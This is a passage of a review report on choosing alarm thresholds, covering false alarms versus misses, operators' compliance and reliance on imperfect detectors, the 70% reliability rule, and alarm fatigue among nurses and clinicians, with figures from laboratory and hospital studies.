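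The objection to a low threshold is that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm that responds to the faintest trace of smoke. Its designer wants to prevent deaths, but the people in the house may learn to ignore it, which may put them at greater risk than a less sensitive alarm would. Wiczorek and Meyer cite an argument that, for this reason, false alarms can be at least as dangerous as misses.

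The term "fail-safe" also wrongly implies that responding to an alert is always safe. A biopsy can injure a healthy patient, and a car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind.

When targets are rare, a low threshold can be impractical even if responding to a false alarm is harmless. Swets and colleagues discuss inspections for cracks in aircraft wings, which are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce more false alarms than an airline can handle. This happens even though a low threshold seems justified, because a miss endangers lives while a false alarm costs money by grounding a sound plane.

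A low threshold is reasonable when checks are quick and harmless and staff can keep up with them. Otherwise, people may ignore the alerts, including those for targets the detector would have missed at a higher threshold.

### Who decides what an error costs?

Every threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. The radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 5% is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises the ratio to 49. Scurich and colleagues call the choice of trade-off a subjective value judgement and warn that the assumptions implicit in current aviation security may not be acceptable to everyone affected. They note that officials can avoid stating how bad each error is by fixing one of the error rates instead. This hides the judgement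 without removing it, because an official who insists on a 99% hit rate in the running example is treating a miss as 12,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The ratio is the number of additional false alarms that the organisation accepts to catch one more target, so people can debate it without knowing the theory. At an airport, false alarms subject travellers to delays and searches, while a miss could kill everyone on a plane. The security agency would be held responsible for the miss but loses little when a traveller waits. If the agency published its ratio, travellers could at least object to it.

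Leaving the threshold to each inspector gives erratic results. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 254 technicians examined them for cracks using ultrasound or electrical currents. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some technicians were better than others at telling cracked metal from sound metal, but a range that wide also means they were applying very different thresholds.

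Users who can adjust a detector's threshold often choose badly. Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a detector for faulty products. The screen displayed the share of faulty products and the cost of each error, which is more than most operators know. When false alarms replaced misses as the costlier error, the students should have raised the likelihood ratio at their threshold almost sixfold, but on average they raised it by a factor of about 1.6. Students who could also see the predictive values adjusted almost correctly for the share of faulty products, but they still gave too little weight to the costs.

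Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with more encouraging results. Participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed nearly as well as people whose system chose the best threshold automatically.

Operators in real workplaces face a harder task than the students did. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) argues that users often cannot find the right setting, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because the information they need is hard to collect. At the 93% setting in the running example, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for every miss. An operator hears all the false alarms but may never learn of the miss, so experience encourages a stricter threshold whether or not one is needed. Users also cannot rely on their preferences. Of the 47 people in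 the spell-checker experiment, 35 had a preference between versions, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the one that had helped them more.

Manufacturers are poorly placed to set the threshold alone, because they do not know each customer's base rate, staffing or costs. The organisation that uses the detector can find these out. Gadala and colleagues recommend testing each detector with its actual users and tasks before setting guidelines. They also warn that giving users control can shift responsibility for failures onto those users.

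Operators still need some freedom to adjust the threshold when they have information about a case that the detector lacks. Botzer and colleagues give the example of heart rate, which is normally faster in smaller children, so a single limit for a whole ward would produce too many alarms for some patients. A nurse could change the limit for one child within a hospital-approved range. The monitor could also make some of these changes itself. Gadala and colleagues report Meyer and Sheridan's suggestion that a monitor for newborns might adjust its threshold as the baby gains weight.

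## How do people respond to alerts that are often wrong?

A low threshold protects people only if they still act on the alerts it produces. In laboratory studies, people respond to fewer alerts, or respond more slowly, when many are false. Giving people a quick way to check each alert largely prevents this, but the effect can return when they are busy.

Psychologists call the weakened response to frequent false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz wrote a 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms, *Cry Wolf*, and later researchers measured how the response changes with the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises two of the early experiments. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when the PPV was 39% or higher,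 but slowly at 25%, the lowest value tested. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75% and counted how many alerts people responded to. Most people responded to roughly the same share of alerts as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about 10% responded to every alert when the PPV was 75% or to none when it was 25%.

Matching, which means responding to the same share of alerts as are true, is a poor strategy when true and false alerts look alike. If 75 of 100 alerts are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 times. Someone who responds to 75 at random catches about 56 true alerts and ignores about 6 false ones, so is right about 62 times. If 25 of the 100 are true, matching again gives about 62 right decisions, while ignoring every alert gives 75.

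Unequal costs do not rescue the strategy. With M for the cost of a miss and A for the cost of a false alarm, as before, a person who responds to a share r of the alerts can expect to lose, per alert:

loss = r × (1 − PPV) × A + (1 − r) × PPV × M

The loss is linear in r, so it is lowest when r is either 0 or 1. The earlier detector gives 90 true alerts and 4,280 false ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, responding to every alert gives a loss of 4,280, and ignoring every alert gives a loss of 90,000. Matching means responding to about 2% of alerts, which gives a loss of about 88,000, only slightly less than ignoring them all. Responding selectively makes sense only when something besides the alert helps separate true alerts from false ones.

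### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested 256 students across four experiments. Each student supervised a simulated plant where a detector showed a red light for containers it judged faulty and a green light for the rest. The student could send a container back for reworking or let it pass, and also earned points by calculating orders for chemicals. The detector caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% without changing the detector. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the detector's actual error counts. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each miss or false alarm.

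In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alert was true. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded to about 16% of alerts when the PPV was 10% and to almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. At PPVs of 50% and below, few students matched their response rate to the PPV, although the average rates looked like matching. Of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alerts, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and 16 responded to some. Those who responded to some usually did so at a rate above the PPV, for example to 66% of alerts when half were true.

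Ignoring the alerts made sense in this game because it earned the most points and left more time for the orders. In a real plant, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, the same habit could be disastrous. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend that when operators cannot check an alert and a miss would do great harm, the organisation should order them to respond to every alert. Airlines already do this with the cockpit system that warns pilots of an imminent collision.

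In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. Most students now checked most alerts at every PPV from 10% to 70%, and nobody in the two conditions with the lowest PPVs ignored 90% or more of the alerts. As a result, 98% of decisions about alerts were correct at a PPV of 10%, compared with only 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%, where more students accepted alerts unchecked. Because checking took time from the orders, students completed an average of about 61 at PPVs of 50% and below, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

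Whether so much checking was worthwhile depends on what a check costs. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for checks that always reveal the truth. Write C for the cost of a check. Ignoring an alert has an expected loss of PPV × M, and responding without checking has an expected loss of (1 − PPV) × A. A check pays when it costs less than either, which means when

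C/M < PPV < 1 − C/A

In the plant, a right decision was worth four points more than a wrong one, so M and A were both 4. At the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds of work on the orders earned roughly 1.1 points. Checking was therefore worth the time only when the PPV was between about 29% and 71%. To score the most points, students should have ignored alerts when the PPV was 10% and accepted them when it was 90%. Many accepted them at 90%, but at 10% they kept checking, although ignoring an alert then was no more likely to be wrong than accepting one at 90%. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking and suggest that people find it worse to miss a fault than to raise a false alarm, even when the penalties are equal.

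Outside the laboratory, such caution is often correct. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and a check is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, checking is worthwhile at any PPV between 0.01% and 90%.

In the third experiment, checking was harder because the 60 students had to look at two measurements, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern was the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of the alerts.

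Adding work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The 12 students with a PPV of 10% ignored most alerts, and 3 of them ignored more than 90%. Those with a PPV of 70% accepted most alerts without checking them. Checking remained the most common response only at 30% and 50%.

| Experiment | Students | Conditions | Usual response at a PPV of 10% | At 70% | At 90% |
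|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No way to check | Ignore | Respond | Respond |
| 2 | 80 | Quick check | Check | Check | Respond |
| 3 | 60 | Slow check | Check | Check | Respond |
| 4 | 60 | Quick check, extra task | Ignore | Respond | Respond |

A busier operator loses more by stopping to check, so C rises and the range in which checking is worthwhile narrows. The students therefore followed the rule more closely in the fourth experiment than in the second. For a designer, however, this means that operators may leave an alert unchecked on a busy shift even if they check it conscientiously on a quiet one.

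Earlier work by Bliss also suggests that being able to check alerts affects how people respond to them. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss reviewed several of his own studies in 2003 and found that at most 12% of people responded to either every alert or none when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

People also adjust with practice, though slowly. Schuler had 125 students keep a drifting circle on target while a detector searched drone photographs for people, at PPVs from 18% to 67%. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was, but they saw after each trial whether their decision had been right. Looking at the photographs lowered their tracking score by about 4 points on average, and finding a person earned at most 5, so by the rule above, checking was never worthwhile. Yet students checked 63% to 85% of alerts in the first quarter of the session,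 depending on the PPV, and still checked 40% to 65% in the last quarter. At a PPV of 18%, the share of alerts they ignored without checking rose from 8% to 36%. The 4-point estimate is rough, because it compares trials in which students chose to look with trials in which they did not, and the students who looked most may also have been worse at tracking.

### Do false alarms change how people treat silence?

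Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that people judge separately whether to comply with a detector's alerts and whether to rely on its silence. Compliance should depend on the PPV (how often alerts are true), and reliance should depend on the NPV (how often silence is correct). Only the detector's record in its current state, alerting or silent, is relevant to each decision.

If people behave this way, lowering the threshold will make them respond less readily to alerts, because more of the alerts are false. But they will be able to look away from the raw data with more confidence while the detector is silent, because it misses fewer targets. If false alarms also make people less willing to rely on that silence, much of this benefit is lost.

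The direct links that Meyer proposed have good support. Schuler combined 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people used an imperfect detector while doing another task. When the PPV was 10 percentage points higher, the share of alerts that people accepted without checking was about 7 points higher. When the NPV was 10 points higher, the share of silences they accepted was about 9 points higher. People also checked less as each value rose, though only three of the studies measured how often they checked alerts and only two measured how often they checked silences. Schuler did not test whether the PPV affected reliance or the NPV affected compliance.

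The plant experiments offer some evidence that people can keep relying on green lights even when many red lights are false. In the first experiment, every student trusted the green light when the NPV was 86% or more, although between half and nine tenths of the red lights were false. But these students could not check the containers, and their only alternative was to rework one that was very probably sound. Students who could check were more sensitive to misses. They checked almost no containers with green lights when the NPV was 98%, but about 40% of them when it was 93%. The experiments cannot rule out a smaller effect of false alarms on reliance, because changing the share of faulty containers moved the PPV and the NPV in opposite directions.

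Schuler also describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which reliance seemed more fragile than compliance. Unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, and reliance fell as much when the NPV dropped from 98% to 93%. The contrast is less striking in terms of errors, because the share of alerts that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences during which there was a fault slightly more than tripled, from 2% to 7%.

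Eye movements are a more direct measure of attention. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, asked 39 student pilots to fly a simulated drone, search for targets on the ground and watch gauges for system failures. One group had no detector and another had a perfect one. A third group's detector gave three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth group's gave three misses and one false alarm.

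When an alert sounded while pilots were inspecting a target, those whose detector was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges. Those whose detector was prone to misses took 4 seconds, about as long as those with a perfect detector. Pilots who had heard more false alarms also spent several extra seconds studying the gauges before they responded. While the detector was silent, pilots spent 19% of their looking time on the gauges if it tended to miss failures, 11% if it tended to give false alarms and 6% if it was perfect.

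The rise from 6% to 11% suggests that false alarms made pilots trust the detector less when it was silent, but that detector had also missed one failure. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found a similar hint in another drone simulation, but the measures were too imprecise to confirm it.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a clearer test, which was also published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and also monitored a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had a detector that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. Another group's detector gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. A third group had a perfect detector, and the remaining students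 worked unaided.

The detector that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to watch the gauge while the detector was silent. Yet they tracked worse during silent periods than students who had the perfect detector. Misses had no comparable effect on compliance. Students whose detector missed most failures responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect detector, while students who heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms.

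Students responded more slowly, which Dixon and colleagues treat as evidence against another possible explanation for the poor tracking. The detector that never missed issued an alert in nine trials out of ten, so students may have watched the gauge to be ready to judge the next alert. But looking at the gauge early should have made their responses faster.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found the same asymmetry when the detector made both kinds of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. Before each image, a red or green light showed whether the detector had found a 3. For two groups, the NPV was 90%,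 and the PPV was 75% for one group and 95% for the other. For the other two groups, the PPV was 90%, and the NPV was 75% for one and 95% for the other.

The researchers measured compliance by how much a red light lowered a student's threshold for reporting a 3, and reliance by how much a green light raised it. Changing the NPV did not significantly affect compliance, but changing the PPV did affect reliance. Students relied on the green light when the PPV was 95% and showed no reliance when it was 75%, although green was right 90% of the time in both groups. Response times followed the same pattern, but students' confidence ratings did not.

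To explain this result, Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target so much that any sign of unreliability makes them keep looking. A common explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses and so come to distrust the whole detector, does not easily account for the result. Students saw a light and received feedback on every image, so both kinds of error were equally visible.

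Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance is therefore useful but incomplete. False alarms can reduce both, whereas misses seem to reduce only reliance. The finding about misses is less certain because it comes from groups of about 8 and 15 students, which are too small to rule out a modest effect on compliance.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did, as one might expect if false alarms do two kinds of damage. Students whose detector gave many false alarms distinguished failures from normal readings less well than those whose detector missed many failures, with a d′ of 2.0 compared with 2.6. They also took more than twice as long to respond, 1.9 seconds compared with 0.9. Their tracking was worse too, though that difference could have been due to chance. Students with no detector had a d′ of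 3.0, so they did better than those whose detector gave many false alarms.

Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite, which is why they advised designers, as described earlier, to accept more false alarms to avoid misses. Their student pilots kept a cursor centred, as if holding an aircraft steady, while a cockpit display warned of approaching traffic. Twelve pilots used a detector that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. Another 12 used a detector with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group's tracking error was about 11% lower, and they recognised conflicts far better, with a d′ of 3.4 compared with 1.9. When tracking was easy, however, they took about a second longer to respond, a mild cry-wolf effect.

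The two studies compared very different detectors:

| Study and detector | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, prone to false alarms | 0 | 32 | 56% | 100% |
| Dixon and colleagues, prone to misses | 32 | 0 | 100% | 56% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, lower threshold | 4 | 16 | about 70% | about 85% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, higher threshold | 10 | 10 | about 78% | about 71% |

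Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold cut misses by more than half while reducing the PPV by only about 8 points. The absence of an alert became more reliable, and the pilots lost little trust in the alerts. Dixon and colleagues compared a detector whose alerts were false nearly half the time with one whose alerts were always true. Their students also heard 72 alerts from the first detector and only 8 from the second, so interruptions alone may account for some of the harm.

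The tasks also differed. To check an alert in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students had to do arithmetic with a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. The pilots only had to judge whether an aircraft would enter a ring drawn on the display. Waiting could make the pilots more accurate, because aircraft on a collision course become easier to recognise as they approach. A student who hesitated over a failed gauge only lost time, because the needle stayed out of range and provided no new evidence.

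Wickens and Colcombe's result also calls for caution. The two detectors were nearly equal in discriminability (d′ of 1.3 and 1.5), and the researchers could not fully explain why the pilots' own d′ rose by much more than that difference. They tested the two thresholds in separate experiments with different pilots, so one group may have been better at the task.

These experiments suggest that lowering a threshold is more likely to help when it prevents many misses, adds few false alarms, and people can check alerts easily. In both experiments, a miss had less serious consequences than a real collision would, so designers can't use the results to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss.

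The researchers also did not test detectors of rare targets. Half the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment contained a failure, and about half of Wickens and Colcombe's aircraft were on conflicting paths. The researchers needed more targets than a realistic base rate would supply, as developers do when they test a detector. The lowest PPV in the plant experiments was 10%, compared with about 2% for the earlier detector, which had 90 true alerts among 4,370. Wickens and Colcombe warn that their results may not hold where the PPV is well below 50%, as it is for some real aviation alerts.

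Most of the participants were also students, who worked for about an hour and often learned immediately whether they were right. Professionals may check alerts more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they have heard thousands of false alarms. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

### The 70% rule

Designers often quote a rule that an automated aid is worse than none if it is right less than 70% of the time. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who counted 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They said the comparisons came from 20 studies, but a later team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 16.

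*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains how the 70% rule arose. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

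Such scores discard much of the data's information. A large benefit in a small study can score 0 because it isn't statistically significant, while a trivial benefit in a large study can score 1. Rein and colleagues instead measured each effect in standard deviations. They dropped several of the earlier studies because these had no suitable unaided group or reported too little detail, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

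The evidence that poor aids do harm was also narrow. Only 2 of the 12 studies found negative effects, and both came from one research group, which used similar simulated flying tasks. One was the 2007 article by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, the data would contain no point at which aids became harmful. In another study, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance on a visual search task by about three standard deviations. Only one study included certified air traffic controllers, and in that study an aid with the same reliability made almost no difference.

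Schuler's meta-analysis also contains a figure of about 70%, but there it is the PPV above which people accepted more alerts than they checked. Under the rule for when to check, that threshold should shift whenever the burden of checking or the harm from an error changes.

A single reliability figure doesn't show whether a detector tends to miss targets or raise false alarms. Both imperfect detectors in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were right 60% of the time. According to Rein and colleagues, the detector prone to false alarms worsened performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures they examined. The detector prone to misses worsened one measure by about one standard deviation and slightly improved the other.

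A reliability figure also leaves out the base rate. In the plant experiments, the detector was right about 61% of the time when 5% of containers were faulty and 76% of the time when 81% were faulty. Its PPV rose from 10% to 90% over that range, and students who could not check went from ignoring most alerts to accepting nearly all of them. Someone who knew only that reliability had risen by 15 points would not have predicted such a change. The PPV does not provide a general cut-off either, because Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the PPV and the benefit of an aid across their mixed set of tasks.

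The FAA wanted a reliability cut-off to help it decide whether to show controllers alerts from a program called Conflict Probe on their main radar screens. The program predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. In one test, engineers counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, including many that no controller would have worried about. The program's reliability score rose each time it correctly gave no alert for such a pair. When Rein and colleagues included all these cases, the program scored above 72%, the top of their confidence interval. When they left them all out, it scored below 39%, the bottom of the interval, even though its alerts were the same.

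## Does alarm fatigue appear in real workplaces, and does it do harm?

Nurses, air traffic controllers and security guards deal with unreliable alerts for years, whereas a laboratory experiment lasts an hour or so. Field researchers have found that nurses are slower to check on a patient whose monitor has recently given many needless alarms. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, seem to respond normally to true alerts even where about half of all alerts are false. Investigators have linked some deaths to alarms that staff did not notice or had turned off, but nobody knows how common such deaths are.

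### What people mean by alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue usually means that people respond less to alerts after heavy exposure to them, especially to false and nuisance alerts. It is usually called alert fatigue when the alerts appear on a doctor's computer. Researchers who use either term may be measuring how many alerts a system produces, how worn down the staff say they feel, or how the staff's responses change. Nurses on a ward with thousands of alarms can feel exhausted by them and still answer every important one promptly.

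In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for a working definition of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for physicians. Only one review gave a way of measuring fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The others mostly reported how many alerts there were and what share doctors accepted or overrode. A high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because doctors are right to override useless alerts, and only three of the reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

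Ray and colleagues propose measuring alarm fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. They have not yet tested this measure, and it requires someone to judge what the right response to each alert was.

### Alarms in intensive care

The best-known count comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients' monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

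Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave only a faint signal on most of the recorded channels, produced 45% of these alarms, so the share of false alarms might be quite different in another month.

Even the true alarms rarely called for treatment. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill if it continues, and 502 were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. About 1 in 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms therefore signalled a sustained emergency.

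Drew and colleagues measured the number and accuracy of alarms but not how nurses responded. Their results therefore show that the conditions for fatigue exist, without establishing that nurses were fatigued.

Figures for false alarms also depend on how researchers define "false". *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier research that classed between 86% and 99.5% of monitor alarms as false. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) avoided the word "false" because its meaning varies so much between studies. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and they called a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

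In this report's terms, 24% of the alarms about patients' conditions in the intensive care unit of a children's hospital were false, 63% were nuisance alerts and 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward in the same hospital, 61% were false, 38% were nuisance alerts and 1% were actionable. Better sensors would therefore remove most of the needless alarms on the ward but only about a quarter of those in intensive care.

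### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues also measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms of all kinds. When an alarm was of a type that could signal a threat to life, they timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or to look in through a window or door. They compared this time with the number of nonactionable (false or nuisance) alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

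| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
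| Ward, 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled times, which come from a curve fitted to all the responses, rise steadily in both units, but the observed times on the ward do not. Nurses there answered half of the alarms from the noisiest patients within 8.3 minutes, a little sooner than for the quietest patients, but a quarter of those alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. The noisiest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the differences between the middle and noisiest groups could be due to chance.

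These results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but also with a nurse having learned that one child's sensor kept slipping. That child's alarms had a low PPV, so she had some reason to finish what she was doing before responding. She had little other information about the alarm, because the text message on her phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

The same hospital later produced stronger evidence that nurses can tell which alarms matter. Researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit for 551 hours, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital gives an average response time of seven minutes, while HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) gives a median of 10.4. Both report that nurses answered actionable alarms in about a minute on average.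 Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, and HealthDay reports that no delay put a patient in danger. Lead author Bonafide concluded that the nurses' intuition was correct.

The nurses seem to have used sensible clues. They responded faster to patients with complex conditions, patients whose alarms they had answered before and children with no family at the bedside. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports response times of 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for the rest.

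Fifty actionable alarms are too few to show that the nurses' judgement was safe. Even if none of 50 delays causes harm, the true rate of harmful delays could be as high as about 6%. Nurses also took 15% longer to respond with each hour of the shift, which would double the response time in five hours. That slowing could come from alarms, ordinary tiredness or work piling up.

Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure in the past two hours. New nurses may also respond faster because they cannot yet tell which alarms are harmless, so their colleagues' slower responses may partly reflect skill.

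### Reminders and drug warnings

Doctors get a different kind of alert when they open a patient's record or prescribe a drug. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York responded to about 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years. Most were reminders of care that was due, such as a vaccination or a cancer test, and the rest warned of drug allergies and interactions.

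A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The results for drug warnings are less firm, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which leaves little room to detect any further decline.

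If the first relationship is causal, adding a fourth reminder to a visit with three would reduce the total number accepted. The acceptance rate would fall to 70% of its old value, so four reminders would produce only as many acceptances as 2.8 did before.

Ancker and colleagues investigated whether clinicians were overloaded or had grown used to the alerts. They followed six newly launched reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance over the following months, which is evidence against habituation. However, they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians may grow used to some alerts but not others.

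Workload, measured by patients and visits per year, made no difference. But a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared, because someone who works one frantic morning a week has a low total.

The effect of repetition may also have a harmless explanation. If a doctor discussed a flu vaccine with a patient in October and the patient refused it, the doctor has good reason to dismiss the same reminder in November, but the clinic's records contain only the dismissal and not the conversation.

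### What nurses report

Surveys record how staff say they feel about alarms and what they usually do. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. The average alarm fatigue score was 17.7 out of 36, with a range of 5 to 28. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not score significantly higher than those who worked fewer, and nurses with more than a year in intensive care did not differ significantly from newer ones. If fatigue simply accumulated with exposure, these groups should differ, though a sample this small could easily miss the difference.

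A larger survey in Beijing, *How Fatigued Are ICU Professional Nurses in Chinese Public Hospitals* (2025), used a different scale and found an average alarm fatigue score of 20.7 out of 52 among 412 nurses. The nurses mostly denied becoming indifferent to repeated alarms or turning alarms off at the start of a shift. The survey was anonymous, but their department heads had promoted it, so some nurses may have been reluctant to admit to either.

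The Beijing researchers also kept a log of alarms, so their study covers all three kinds of measurement. Equipment in the department gave 621 alarms a day, of which 56% were false. Nurses responded to 76% of alarms within a minute, but in two thirds of cases they only silenced the sound. They went to the bedside to check and treat the patient for 27% of alarms. These response times are not comparable with the much slower ones recorded in Philadelphia, where a response counted only when a nurse looked at the patient. The Beijing researchers judged that about 69% of the alarms that nurses only silenced needed nothing more. They do not report whether any patient suffered because of the others.

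Self-reports can also conflict with measurements. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, many nurses in a newborn intensive care unit said they answered alarms faster when parents were in the room. On the Philadelphia ward, the median response time was 12 minutes with family present and 6 minutes without. The two units may have differed, or the intensive care nurses may have misjudged their own speed.

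Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, interviewed 15 nurses in Hangzhou. The nurses described constant watching, fragmented work, and fear that doctors would blame them for the numbers on the screen. Some still heard alarms after going home. Their experience is closer to being unable to stop paying attention than to indifference. Alarms can harm the people who answer them even if no patient waits too long, and a hospital that measured only response times would miss this harm.

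### Deaths linked to alarms

In January 2010, a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital after his heart rate had fallen for about 20 minutes. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) reports that none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps at the central station or seeing the messages on three hallway signs. Somebody had also turned off a separate crisis alarm at the bedside the night before, but investigators gave more weight to desensitisation. Drew and colleagues quote the federal finding that the nurses' failure to recall the alarms was "indicative of alarm fatigue" and that this fatigue contributed to the death.

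That reasoning is partly circular, because the main evidence of fatigue was the missing response that fatigue was meant to explain. The nurses might also have failed to respond because they were busy elsewhere, or because each assumed that a colleague was dealing with the alarm.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 138 deaths related to alarm-system failures between 2010 and June 2015, according to BRINK News' *Thwarting 'Alert Fatigue' in Healthcare*. Excessive alarms were the likely root cause of many of them. In 2013 the Commission named alarm fatigue the most common contributor to serious alarm-related incidents.

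These reports show that patients have died after staff missed or disabled alarms. They do not give a death rate, because nobody counted the alarms that staff answered in time or the deaths that hospitals failed to report. They also combine different causes of unanswered alarms, such as a nurse who no longer notices the sound, a monitor with its volume turned down and a loose cable, though only the first is fatigue in the strict sense.

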